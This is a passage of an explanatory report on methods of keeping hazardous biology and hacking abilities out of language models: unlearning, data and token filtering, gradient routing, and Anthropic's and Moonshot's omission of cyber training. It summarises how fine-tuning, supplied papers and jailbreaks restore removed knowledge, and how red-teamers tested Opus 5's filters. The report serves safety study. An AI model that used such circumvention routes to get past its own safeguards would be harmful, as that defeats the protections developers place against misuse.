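The distinction also helps to explain why unlearning damages nearby knowledge. Triantafillou and colleagues point out that a sample of examples does not fully determine which behaviour the developer has in mind. A set of papers on dangerous viruses is also a sample of virology, and of biology. RMU has to generalise beyond the papers to be useful, but the papers don't determine how far it should generalise. The retain text could mark the boundary, and Li and colleagues collected harmless biology texts for this purpose. However, they found that RMU worked better with Wikipedia articles as the retain text, because text too similar to the forget text tended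 to teach the model the forbidden subject again.

### Unlearning behind a server

Most of these problems matter less to a developer that never releases the weights. Users of a hosted model can't retrain it unless the developer lets them, so hiding knowledge may be nearly as safe as removing it. Deeb and Roger accept that safety doesn't strictly require removal, but they warn that developers find it hard to tell whether they have hidden knowledge well enough.

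Diamant and colleagues' results give some support to this use. Their strongest extractions usually depended on access to the weights. On Llama 3 in biology, two attacks that used only conversation never raised the score above 26% for any of the five unlearning methods, while an attack that used the weights reached 62%. But the choice of unlearning method matters. One of the conversational attacks raised the score of Zephyr-7B after ELM from 27% to 54%, more than the weight-based attack did.

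Unlearning can also serve as a backup when refusal training fails. A user who tricks a hosted model into ignoring its refusal training normally gets the answer, but may get gibberish if the model has also undergone unlearning. If the developer sells fine-tuning, as OpenAI did with GPT-3.5 Turbo, a customer could use it to restore the knowledge. Li and colleagues propose applying unlearning again after the customer's training, just before the model goes into service. The developer would then have to check each customer's version for damage.

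Li and colleagues suggest combining unlearning with gating for people who need the removed knowledge. The public would use the unlearned model, and approved virologists and security professionals would use the original. The developer has to verify who these people are and what they intend to do, and a student who fails the vetting would have only a model that may answer virology questions no better than chance.

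## Training data filtered so that a model never learns

Data filtering avoids the problem that Deeb and Roger found with unlearning, because a model that was never trained on a subject has no hidden knowledge of it for retraining to recover. Filtering is expensive to study, however, because researchers have to train a new model from scratch for each version of the data. AI companies can afford this, but in 2025 O'Brien and colleagues complained that the companies that reported filtering did not say how they did it, how much data they removed or what difference it made. O'Brien's team therefore trained their own models and published the comparison.

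### Deep Ignorance

O'Brien and colleagues came from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the University of Oxford. They trained several language models that differed only in their training data. Each had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion came from general web text. The last 50 billion, used in a final phase that developers often call mid-training, included more high-quality and specialised material.

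To build the filter, the researchers had another language model pick out about 6,000 telling terms from about 24,000 papers on the subjects that WMDP covers. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about nine in ten, went straight into the training data. A small classifier could then identify which of the rest were really about the hazardous subjects. A notice asking people to cover their coughs, for example, may mention pathogens without teaching anything dangerous. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing as training the model.

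The strong filter skipped the classifier and removed every document that the word list had flagged, which was 8.42% of documents in the first phase and 9.36% in the last. The weak filter did the same in the first phase but used the classifier in the last, where it removed 4.96%. Flagged documents that the classifier had approved replaced the removed ones, so the model still trained on a normal amount of science. Both filtered models trained on some of the remaining text more than once to reach 550 billion tokens.

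The unfiltered model answered about half of the WMDP biology questions correctly, and the filtered models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. The effect was clearest when the researchers withheld the four answer options. A model that sees the options can gain some points by ruling out unlikely answers.

Scores on general knowledge, common sense and language hardly changed, although the strong filter slightly lowered the MMLU score. O'Brien and colleagues had not expected removing a tenth of the training data to have so little effect. They concluded that developers should worry more about filtering too little than too much. That may be less true of a model that professional biologists rely on, since the small models in the study were too weak to help with advanced research even without filtering.

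### Ten thousand steps of retraining

The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on papers about the hazardous subjects, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models' scores rose but stayed clearly below the unfiltered model's.

For comparison, the researchers protected other models with circuit breaking, a method that, like RMU, scrambles a model's activations when the text resembles the forget domain. Those models returned to the level of the unfiltered model after a little retraining. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles also undid circuit breaking but had no effect on the filtered models. Someone who adapts a filtered model for ordinary use is therefore unlikely to restore the missing biology by accident.

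Ten thousand steps sounds like a lot, but the amount of text was small compared with pretraining:

300 million ÷ 550 billion ≈ 0.05%

The hostile fine-tuning used about one token for every 1,800 that the model had already read. It was also small compared with what the filter had taken out. If the removed documents were of average length, the strong filter removed about 47 billion tokens, more than 150 times as many as the attack put back. (Much of that text was harmless, since the classifier would have approved nearly half of the flagged documents in the final phase.)

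The experiment therefore shows that a filtered model is still behind after a modest amount of reteaching, but not how much more text would close the gap or whether better text would close it sooner. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that this is not much fine-tuning in absolute terms, and that anyone able to run 100 steps could run several thousand more at little extra cost. They call their models tamper-resistant rather than robust because they do not expect filtering to withstand unlimited good data.

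They think the data may be harder to get. Based on what WMDP cost to develop, they suggest that a good collection of training texts could cost tens of thousands of dollars and need expert help. In the cost model, most of the restoration cost *R* would then be the price of the text, at least for the first person to restore the knowledge.

The study was also limited to multiple-choice tests of models that could not handle images and had not been trained as chatbots. A larger model might learn more from the same 300 million tokens.

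Filtering also seems to work better on knowledge than on behaviour. Other researchers had filtered toxic and generally harmful text from training data, and the resulting models were sometimes easier to trick after safety training. O'Brien and colleagues tested some of those models and found that they did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. They suspect this is because knowledge of a particular virus comes from a small number of documents, which a filter can remove, while insulting someone or agreeing to a bad request takes no special knowledge and can be learned from almost any text.

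### Filtering single tokens

A document filter has to keep or discard a whole page, even if only one paragraph is dangerous. Models can learn from small fragments. OpenAI's early model GPT-2, for example, picked up some basic French from phrases quoted on English pages. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore tried removing individual tokens and keeping the rest of each page.

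The researchers tried to keep models from learning medicine (the forget domain) while preserving other knowledge, including biology (part of the retain domain). Their models had 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, and models of this size are too weak to show any truly dangerous ability. They chose medicine because it is harmless and common enough for small models to learn.

The researchers tried two kinds of token filtering. Loss masking left medical words in the text the model read but did not train the model to predict them. Removal also replaced each of these words with a blank placeholder, so the model never saw them. Removal hides more than loss masking does, but it leaves gaps in sentences.

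Someone first has to decide which tokens are medical, and that depends on context. "Virus", for example, may refer to a disease or a computer program. Rathi and Radford labelled a sample of documents using a tool that breaks down a larger model's activations into features that people can describe in words. They then used those labels to train a small classifier that takes little compute to run. Its predictions differed from the labels about 11% of the time.

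Filtering became much less effective when the researchers added more errors. A developer with a poor classifier could compensate by removing more text and training a larger model on the rest, but heavier filtering also made the models worse at everything else.

### What "7,000 times" means

In the study, removing tokens slowed the largest model's learning of medicine by a factor of more than 7,000, compared with about 30 for filtering whole documents.

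To get these figures, Rathi and Radford measured each filtered model's loss on medical text, which is lower when the model predicts the text better. They then worked out how little computing an unfiltered model would need to do equally badly:

slowdown = *C* ÷ *C*′

Here *C* is the computing used to train the filtered model, and *C*′ is the computing an unfiltered model needs to reach the same loss on medical text. If the filtered model trains for 7,000 hours, it predicts medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained for one hour when the filtering removes tokens, or about 233 hours when it removes whole documents.

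The ratio looks dramatic partly because loss falls slowly as compute increases. If loss were proportional to *C*^(−0.05), where *C* is compute and the exponent is invented for illustration, a 7,000-fold slowdown would mean a loss 56% higher than the unfiltered model's, and a 30-fold slowdown would mean a loss 19% higher. That difference is still large, but much smaller than the difference between 7,000 and 30.

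The slowdown measures how little the model learned during pretraining, not the effort needed to restore the knowledge. Someone who restores it starts with a model that has already learned English and biology, and can train it on unfiltered medical text.

The slowdown grew with model size for both kinds of filtering. This is encouraging for developers of larger models, but Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, because a very capable model might learn a subject from the few passages the filter misses.

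The largest filtered models also did poorly on other tests of medical knowledge. On two sets of medical exam questions, they scored about as well as guessing. On people's everyday health questions, the token-filtered models answered correctly at most a tenth as often as the unfiltered model, and one described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. Document filtering had a milder effect.

Token filtering made the models slightly worse at biology, the subject closest to medicine, but not measurably worse at other sciences or the humanities. It was also more precise than document filtering. Among models that were equally bad at medical text, the token-filtered ones were better at biology than the document-filtered ones.

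### Refusing questions about an unknown subject

A model trained without text about a danger might not recognise a dangerous question, which would make refusal training harder. Earlier studies of toxic text had found a similar effect. Rathi and Radford tested for this by training their models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones.

The model with token removal refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model but refused few additional ordinary questions. The model with loss masking refused slightly less often than the unfiltered model. The document-filtered model learned to tell the two kinds of question apart poorly, and refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions.

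Rathi and Radford think the token-filtered models were learning to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. This is easier than judging whether a familiar word is part of an insult. But words from all the missing subjects are unfamiliar, so those subjects are hard to tell apart. The filtered models separated medicine from other subjects nearly as well as the unfiltered one, but struggled to separate neurology from infectious disease. A developer could teach such a model to refuse all medical questions, but would find it hard to make an exception for one branch.

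### Ten times as durable, or one and a half

Rathi and Radford also tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning each of the largest models on medical text until it predicted such text as well as the unfiltered model did. The document-filtered model needed 1.5 times as much text as a model treated with RMU. The model trained with loss masking needed 3 times as much, and the model trained with token removal needed 13 times as much.

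The figure for document filtering is surprisingly low given that O'Brien and colleagues found the method more than ten times as durable as earlier safeguards, but the two teams measured different things.

| | O'Brien and colleagues | Rathi and Radford |
|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | hazardous biology | medicine |
| Largest model | 6.9 billion parameters | 1.8 billion parameters |
| Compared with | circuit breaking | RMU |
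| Measure | test score after a set amount of retraining | text needed to match the unfiltered model |
| Advantage of document filtering | more than 10 times | 1.5 times |

Much of the difference probably comes from how much of its lost ability a model must regain to count as recovered. In an invented example, an unlearned model regains 90% of its lost ability after a million tokens of retraining but needs 100 million to regain all of it, while a filtered model improves steadily and catches up after 150 million. Measured at full recovery, filtering looks only 1.5 times as durable, but measured after a million tokens it looks far better. Rathi and Radford saw this pattern when they retrained their models, with the RMU model improving sharply almost immediately and the filtered models improving gradually.

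The subject being filtered also matters. Medical remarks appear all over the web, in pages about sport, cookery or history, and a filter that keeps or removes whole documents will miss many of them. The hazardous biology in WMDP is much narrower, and O'Brien and colleagues deliberately removed too much rather than too little. Model size may also have contributed, because Rathi and Radford found that RMU lost durability faster than filtering as models grew. Neither team varied these conditions one at a time, so it is hard to say how much each one matters.

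Someone who wants to misuse a model may be satisfied with most of the missing ability, in which case the measure used by O'Brien and colleagues is more relevant. But a given document filter may not be ten times as durable as unlearning. Filtering can also be much less durable in other kinds of model. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, restored what filtering had removed from protein models for about $80 of computing.

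### Information supplied in the prompt

A user can give a model new information without retraining it, by pasting a scientific paper into the prompt or by connecting the model to a search engine so it can find the paper itself. The weights stay the same, but the model can use the paper for as long as the text is in its context window.

O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 new questions based on the summaries of papers about hazardous biology. They designed the questions to be hard for a non-expert but trivial for anyone who had the right summary. The models took a closed-book version of the test, with only the question, and an open-book version that included the summary.

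The filtered models did little better than guessing on the closed-book test, but almost as well as the unfiltered model on the open-book test. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the small remaining gap may exist because some background knowledge helps even when the answer is provided.

This weakness is difficult to remove with more filtering. The filtered model can use the summary because it can read and reason, which it learned from all of its training data. Filtering out enough text to prevent this would make the model useless for everything else.

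Circuit breaking did stop models from using an answer given in the prompt, because it disrupts their processing of anything that resembles the forget domain. Filtering and circuit breaking therefore complement each other, and models with both resisted the researchers' attacks better than models with either one.

But every defence the researchers tested, including the combination, failed when they fine-tuned the models and also supplied the summaries. This was probably because the fine-tuning disabled the circuit breaking and the summaries then provided the facts that the filter had kept out. Someone who has downloaded the weights could do both.

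In OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues attributed part of the improvement in biology to web browsing, which also suggests that a serious attacker would not rely only on what the model learned in training.

It is less clear how much harm follows from this. Someone who already has the dangerous paper can read it without a model, so the model adds only help in understanding and applying it. Kyle O'Brien found this fairly reassuring in the summer of 2025, when people mostly used language models as chatbots. By autumn 2026 O'Brien had changed position. AI agents could carry out long technical tasks, and O'Brien, who already knew how to program, was getting a great deal of help from them. A model that can also do the work adds much more than one that can only explain the paper.

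A developer can more easily control the information supplied to a model that runs on its own servers. A model that lacks the knowledge has to look it up and reason about it at length, and Rathi and Radford point out that this gives automatic monitors more text for detecting what the user is doing.

### Gradient routing and distillation

Researchers have proposed two other ways of keeping knowledge out of a model, both of which rely less on a perfect filter.

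Gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains the model on the dangerous texts but confines what it learns from them to a reserved part of the network. When the model trains on text labelled as virology, for example, only the reserved weights change. After training, the developer deletes that part. This is the closest a trained model comes to MIT's position with Kerberos, because the developer knows in advance which part to remove.

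Its main attraction is that it may work even when some labels are missing. If the reserved part has already learned a lot of virology, the model may also use that part when it trains on an unlabelled virology paper, so the new knowledge ends up there too. A filter would let that paper through. Rathi and Radford say the method could do this in principle, and they mention later work on it by Shilov and colleagues. An obvious risk is that some of the knowledge will end up in the part that the developer keeps.

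The other method combines unlearning with distillation, which can omit an ability as well as pass one on. The developer applies unlearning to a finished model, then trains a new model from scratch to imitate the old model's outputs. Unlearning may only have hidden the knowledge, but if it never appears in those outputs, the new model has little opportunity to learn it.

According to Rathi and Radford, Lee and colleagues found in 2025 that a model made this way could match one trained only on harmless data. O'Brien and colleagues note that the imitating models had at most 500 million parameters, so the result may not hold for models hundreds or thousands of times larger. The developer also has to pay to train a second model, and unlearning was attractive largely because it cost little.

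### Developers that report filtering

Rathi and Radford wrote in February 2026 that most leading developers used some basic filtering for safety, and cited reports from OpenAI, Google and Meta. Researchers at Anthropic published a filtering experiment in 2025, with results broadly similar to those of O'Brien and colleagues. *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (AISI, 2026) says that some developers have given filtering as a reason they could release a model's weights.

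These reports seldom show what a filter achieved. Moonshot AI was an exception when it announced the open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026. The company said it had removed data related to hacking while keeping general programming tasks. It said it wanted to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" (quoted in AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*, 2026).

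Moonshot also trained a version on the unfiltered data and compared it with the released model on a test of exploiting known flaws in real software. The unfiltered version solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released model solved 81.0%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%, while DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model, solved 85.7% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

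The removal doubled the model's failures, from 9.5% of tasks to 19%. But without it, the new model would have scored 57.2 percentage points higher than Kimi K3, and the removal reduced that lead by only 9.5 points, or about a sixth. Moonshot deserves credit for publishing this comparison, since it makes the company's own safeguard look modest.

One reason for the small effect may be that Moonshot began filtering only after pretraining. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of Kimi K3 with much more training after pretraining. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that the company removed security material from mid-training and from reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for succeeding at tasks. The new model therefore probably kept whatever Kimi K3 had learned about security in pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues, by contrast, filtered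 their data from the start of pretraining.

Hacking may also be harder to filter than biology. Much of the hazardous biology in WMDP consists of facts from particular papers, whereas finding a flaw in a program depends on understanding programs, which is what customers want from a coding model. According to Maier, Moonshot found that its model had become better at hacking, though no one had set out to teach it to hack, because security material was mixed in with the general data.

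Outside tests suggest that much of the ability remained. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the released model matched Claude Mythos 5, a closed model Anthropic had released in June, on three simulated networks. No earlier open-weight model had reached that level. Neither model completed the hardest network. Moonshot had promised only to stay behind the best closed models, though, and a model can be behind them and still be very good at breaking into computers.

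### The cost to beneficial science

Filtering out a dangerous subject also makes the model less useful to people who study it for good reasons. A critic could also argue that a model with a search tool will find the missing facts anyway. If so, the developer has given up useful science for a safeguard that doesn't work, and might do better to keep the knowledge in and monitor how people use it.

The two filtering studies suggest that the loss can be small, but both measured it mainly with textbook questions and predictions of ordinary scientific text. Neither used boundary questions like those of Diamant and colleagues, which revealed large losses in unlearned models that had good general scores. A filter that removes nearly a tenth of all documents because of the words they contain could well cause similar losses on questions a specialist would ask.

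O'Brien has defended filtering against discouraging reports from inside AI companies. These reports are hard to judge unless the company says how carefully it filtered and whether it replaced the removed documents with harmless ones on related subjects. In O'Brien's experience, adding extra general biology documents made up for most of the loss.

The developer of a hosted model can also train one version on filtered data for the public, then train a copy further on the removed material for approved scientists. Both O'Brien and colleagues and Rathi and Radford have suggested versions of this. Rathi and Radford expect that a developer could put the material back without repeating all of pretraining, although doing so would still be expensive for an attacker. O'Brien and colleagues also suggest giving trusted users a filtered model with access to a database of the sensitive papers, which would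 make the open-book result useful.

These arrangements depend on restricting access to the model, so they don't work for open weights. A biologist who downloads a filtered model can put the missing papers in the prompt, and the model will answer questions about them nearly as well as an unfiltered one. Filtering therefore hinders science less than one would expect from the closed-book scores, but someone trying to misuse the model would use the same method.

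By autumn 2026 O'Brien thought that *Deep Ignorance* had been too optimistic. It had emphasised how well filtering kept a model from learning a dangerous subject, and should have said more about how an attacker with the model's weights could get around it. O'Brien worried that companies were treating filtering as a complete solution, and expected even aggressive filters to stop working as models became more capable. An open-weight model would need a safeguard that prevented it both from learning the subject later and from reasoning about it when someone supplied text on it. O'Brien urged open-weight developers to invest immediately in finding such a safeguard, and thought that more of the existing techniques would not be enough.

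## Claude models trained without cybersecurity tasks

O'Brien expected data filters to stop working as models became more capable. In 2026 something similar happened with two versions of Claude Opus, Anthropic's line of large general-purpose models. Anthropic had trained both without cybersecurity tasks. On one test, the first version, Opus 4.8, wrote a complete attack in 2 of 410 attempts. Opus 5, released eight weeks later, did so in 99. No outsider had restored the ability. According to Anthropic, the newer model had become better at computer work in general, which included attacking software.

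### What Anthropic left out

Anthropic first tried to reduce a Claude model's cyber abilities with Opus 4.7, which Bathgate's *‘We experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities’* dates to 16 April 2026. A week earlier, the company had announced a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, which it offered only to selected partners because of its hacking ability. In the Opus 4.7 announcement, Anthropic said it had experimented during training with ways to "differentially reduce" the model's cyber abilities, meaning to lower them more than its other abilities. The announcement does not explain how Anthropic tried to do this or how well it worked.

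Outside tests don't show whether Opus 4.7 would have scored much higher without Anthropic's experiment or about the same. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives AISI's results on expert-level tasks. Opus 4.7 passed 48.6% of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 52.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6%. Opus 4.7 was well behind Mythos Preview but close to GPT-5.4, another leading model of the time.

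According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, the company intentionally avoided training its next two models, Opus 4.8 (released on 28 May) and Opus 5 (released on 24 July), on cyber tasks.

After pretraining, developers give a model tasks such as fixing a program and reward it for succeeding. Anthropic says it kept cybersecurity out of tasks like these. Its description of Opus 5's training data mentions public web pages and some filtering, but not the removal of texts about security. Opus 5 was probably trained on a good deal of text about hacking, whereas O'Brien and colleagues kept text about hazardous biology out of their models' training data.

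### Eight weeks between two models

A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that an attacker could use, and an exploit is code that uses it. Making a program crash may be enough to reveal a vulnerability, but turning the crash into control of the program usually takes several more steps, any of which can fail.

Four of the tests in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 allow a comparison with both Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview:

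- ExploitBench gives the model 41 known vulnerabilities in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, together with the official fixes, and asks it to write exploits.
- OSS-Fuzz gives it about 830 starting points in open-source programs and asks it to find a vulnerability from each and exploit it, without hints.
- The Firefox test gives it crashes that an earlier Claude model found in an old version of the browser and asks it to develop a working exploit.
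- CyScenarioBench, from the security company Irregular, asks it to carry out attacks with many dependent stages on simulated organisations that have monitoring and staff.

Anthropic switched off its filters for these tests, so the scores describe the models themselves and not what an ordinary customer could get from them. The last column of the table is a simple calculation from the published scores:

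share of gap closed = (Opus 5 − Opus 4.8) ÷ (Mythos 5 − Opus 4.8)

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, full exploits | 2 | 99 | 132 | 75% |
| OSS-Fuzz, targets with any success | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% | 99% |
| OSS-Fuzz, complete exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 | 31% |
| Firefox, working exploits in 250 attempts | 22 | 131 | 221 | 55% |
| CyScenarioBench, challenges completed | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% | 41% |

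The comparison between the two Opus models matters most because Anthropic says it left the same training out of both. If so, the higher scores did not come from a decision to start teaching Opus to hack. Opus still got better at hacking without that training, and much better on most of these tests.

Some of the increases were more gradual than they look. ExploitBench also awards up to 16 points per attempt for the separate skills that go into an exploit. The average score nearly doubled, from 5.6 for Opus 4.8 to 10.1 for Opus 5, while the number of full exploits rose about fiftyfold. This can happen whenever a task needs many steps in a row. For example, if a hypothetical model had a 50% chance of succeeding at each of five steps, it would finish 3% of its attempts (0.5⁵). At 80% per step, it would finish 33% (0.8⁵). A developer that looks only at finished attacks may therefore think that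 leaving out a capability is working until shortly before the model gains it.

The comparison on OSS-Fuzz exploits is less certain because both models nearly always failed at the full task. Out of about 830 targets, Opus 5 completed 4 exploits and Mythos 5 completed 13, so some of the difference could be luck.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 reports that Opus 4.7 produced a working exploit in 3 of its 250 attempts (1.2%) on the Firefox test. The three Opus models went from 3 to 22 to 131 working exploits in about fourteen weeks, although Anthropic had tried to hold back the cyber abilities of all three. On OSS-Fuzz, however, Opus 4.7 got slightly further than Opus 4.8 on a few targets. The Firefox test left out some of the browser's protections, and Mozilla had already fixed the vulnerabilities, so these exploits would not have worked on an up-to-date copy of Firefox.

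By July, Opus 5 was also close to Mythos Preview, the model that Anthropic had considered too risky for general release in April. Opus 5 averaged slightly more points on ExploitBench (10.1 against 9.9), though Mythos Preview had done better on Firefox, with 177 working exploits.

### How general ability filled the gap

Opus 5 improved at many things besides hacking. Anthropic reports that the model more than doubled Opus 4.8's performance on Frontier-Bench, a test that includes difficult software engineering, and was much better at checking its own work and retrying until it succeeded. In one of the company's examples, Opus 5 traced a bug in a popular open-source program to its cause and also fixed an unusual case that the community's repair had missed, which is the sort of case an attacker looks for.

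Opus 5 almost caught up with Mythos 5 at finding vulnerabilities, which is close to ordinary debugging. It closed between 31% and 75% of the gap in writing exploits, a more specialised task. This is roughly what we would expect if the ability came from general programming skill. It also suggests that a developer can't keep a model from learning to find vulnerabilities without making it worse at finding bugs, a skill customers pay for.

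Anthropic also did not optimise Sonnet 5, a less capable Claude model, for cyber tasks, and likewise attributes its skill at them to general ability. Sonnet 5 wrote no full exploits on ExploitBench and completed only 3.3% of the CyScenarioBench challenges. Models with little or no targeted training can therefore differ greatly in cyber skill, depending on their general ability.

Anthropic improved Opus 5's general abilities, such as persistence, and left out practice on hacking problems, and the model became much better at hacking. OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss had hinted at this result a year earlier, when practice on hacking problems did not fix that model's general weaknesses.

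After testing OpenAI's GPT-5.5, AISI concluded that cyberattack ability is increasingly a by-product of improvements in areas such as autonomy and programming, according to The Decoder. The evidence for this trend therefore extends beyond Anthropic's models.

In the cost model, someone who wanted the ability missing from Opus 4.8 did not have to bear the cost of restoring it (*R*) or of a substitute (*S*). They could wait eight weeks for the next model, and would then only have to get past Anthropic's filters. Anthropic had supplied the missing ability itself, apparently as a side effect of improving the product.

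### Attacks on simulated networks

Anthropic interprets the results to mean that Opus 5 nearly equals Mythos 5 at finding vulnerabilities but remains well behind at exploiting them. AISI ran a different test on an earlier version of Opus 5 and found a smaller gap. Anthropic included AISI's findings word for word in the system card.

AISI used three cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. It gave the model a foothold in each network and an objective.

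The first range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network and takes 32 steps. Opus 5 completed it in 8 of 10 attempts, which AISI considered comparable to Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5, which AISI tested earlier in 2026, completed it in 2 of 10 attempts. Only Mythos Preview had completed it before GPT-5.5.

The second range, Doing Life, is similar but has some basic defences, such as antivirus software on every machine. No model had completed it. Opus 5 got to step 22 of 23, one further than any earlier model, but on average it completed fewer steps than the two Mythos models.

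The third range, Cooling Tower, imitates an industrial control system. Only Mythos Preview had completed it, in 3 of 10 attempts. Opus 5 did not complete it, although on average it got further than Mythos 5.

AISI concluded that Opus 5 could attack small company networks with weak security once it had access to them, about as well as the Mythos models could. Nobody was defending the simulated networks, and AISI recorded alarms without acting on them, so the results are little evidence of how the model would do against well-defended companies. But AISI thought the model would probably have done better with a larger computing budget.

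The two readings are compatible because they concern different skills. AISI builds its ranges around common weaknesses, such as outdated software, configuration mistakes and reused passwords. An attacker has to notice these and combine them over many steps, but may never need to write the kind of browser exploit that Anthropic tested. Opus 5's general improvements should help a lot with noticing and combining such weaknesses.

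This explanation is incomplete, because CyScenarioBench also tests long attacks with many stages, and Mythos 5 was clearly ahead on it. Its simulated organisations respond to intrusions, which may favour the stronger model, but the published results are not detailed enough to confirm this.

AISI's result is probably more useful than the number of browser exploits for judging how dangerous Opus 5 could be without its filters, because many real attackers get in through old software and stolen passwords. A model that is behind only at the most specialised part of hacking could still do serious damage to a small company.

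### Why nobody can say how much the omission achieved

Anthropic's announcement mentions the omission of cybersecurity tasks and the remaining gap in exploitation close together, but does not claim that one caused the other. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Nears Mythos 5 on Finding Bugs, but Falls Short*, however, reported that Anthropic presented the gap as a deliberate outcome. In *Claude Opus 5*, a commentary on the system card, thezvi also attributed the model's weakness at the most worrying tasks partly to avoiding the relevant training.

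The effect of the omission on a given test would be:

effect = score of Opus 5 with cyber training − score of Opus 5 without it

Opus 5, which was trained without cybersecurity tasks, wrote 99 full exploits on ExploitBench. No score exists for the same model with that training, so we don't know how many exploits the omission prevented. It prevented 11 if the model with cyber training would have written 110, and 201 if it would have written 300. Both of these totals are invented, but both are consistent with everything Anthropic has published.

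To measure the effect of leaving out the cyber tasks, Anthropic would have to train a second Opus 5 that was identical except for those tasks, then publish the results. Moonshot published such a comparison for Kimi K3.1 Pro, but it removed different material from a different model, so its result can't be assumed to apply to Opus 5.

Mythos 5 is a poor stand-in for the missing model. Opus 5 costs half as much as Fable 5, the filtered public version of Mythos 5's underlying model, so Opus 5 may be smaller or cheaper to run. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* notes that Anthropic has not disclosed Opus 5's size, design, training data or methods. Differences in any of these could account for part of the gap.

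The Mythos line also seems to be unusually good at exploitation. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at exploiting weaknesses in code. An ordinary model with full cyber training might also have fallen short of that level. Anthropic says that Opus 5 approached Mythos 5 on a fifth test, ExploitGym, when each model had two hours per task. But each model judged whether its own exploits had used the intended vulnerability, so the two may have applied different standards.

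Some evidence suggests that the omission made a difference. Opus 5 equals or beats Mythos 5 on many other tests, including some of the hardest programming ones. If only general ability mattered, Opus 5 should have been nearly as good at exploitation. Its weakness was concentrated in cybersecurity, which Anthropic had left out, and within that, in the part furthest from ordinary programming.

However, Opus 5 was also behind Mythos 5 in biology research, particularly in long projects that a model carries out by itself. The announcement does not mention leaving biology tasks out of Opus 5's training. Mythos 5 may just be better at certain long and difficult tasks, including writing exploits.

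The comparison between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 avoids some of these problems, but it still can't show how far the ability would have risen under a different policy, only that it rose while the policy stayed the same. It also depends on Anthropic's own account of what it left out. The company does not define a cyber task, and repairing a memory error, for example, could count as either security or ordinary programming. The training data also included text written by other models. If some of that text came from a model with better hacking skills, Opus 5 might have picked up some of those skills without any task that looked like cybersecurity, though there is no public evidence that this happened.

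Even so, the omission may have delayed a cheap and widely available model from matching Mythos 5's ability to exploit vulnerabilities. A delay of a few months could have given software makers time to fix vulnerabilities, which would be a reasonable aim for this kind of omission. The published results don't show whether there was any delay.

### The filters on Opus 5

Anthropic left cybersecurity tasks out of Opus 5's training but still gave it filters like those on Fable 5, because it was much better at cyber tasks than Opus 4.8. One automatic check examines the model's internal activations in every conversation. If it finds something suspicious, a second model helps decide whether to block the exchange.

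The filters block exploit writing, penetration testing (trying to break into a system with its owner's permission) and searches for vulnerabilities in compiled programs, whose source code is usually unavailable. Unlike Fable 5, Opus 5 is allowed to look for vulnerabilities in source code, because programmers need to find them in their own work. Anthropic expected the filters to activate about 85% less often than on Fable 5. In Anthropic's own apps, Opus 4.8 answers the blocked requests by default.

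Anthropic left cyber tasks out of Opus 4.8's training, but filters provided almost all of the protection on two tests. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known vulnerabilities from a description, Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 succeeded 78.8% of the time without filters and 1.0% with them. On the Firefox test, the filters reduced its successes to zero.

Outside testers working for Anthropic had little success getting past the filters on Opus 5. Trajectory Labs spent about 100 hours and completed one forbidden task, using a method that Anthropic does not expect to work widely. Another tester, 10a Labs, spent around 16 hours and completed none. A determined attacker could spend far longer, and Anthropic does not claim that the filters are perfect.

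The omission itself seems to have done little harm to legitimate users, since Opus 5 is excellent at programming and nearly as good as Mythos 5 at finding vulnerabilities. The filters hinder them more, because a professional penetration tester has to apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program to have the blocks removed. A company that published its model's weights could not restrict access this way. It would have to rely on the omission alone, and the growth in ability from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 suggests that this would not work for long.

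### Opus 5.5

The gap in exploitation did not last. On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, which it found substantially better than Opus 5 on almost all of its cyber tests. Three weeks later it released Opus 5.5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 equalled or beat both earlier models on every cyber test in the card, and *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), also from Anthropic, reports that it cost 40% less to run than Opus 5.

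It is unclear whether Anthropic still avoided cyber training for Opus 5.5. The summary of the Opus 5 card states that the company had not specifically trained that model for cyber tasks, but the cyber part of the Opus 5.5 summary has no such statement. If Anthropic kept the policy, general ability closed the rest of the gap in two months, which would be much stronger evidence against this kind of omission than if the company had dropped the policy after two models.

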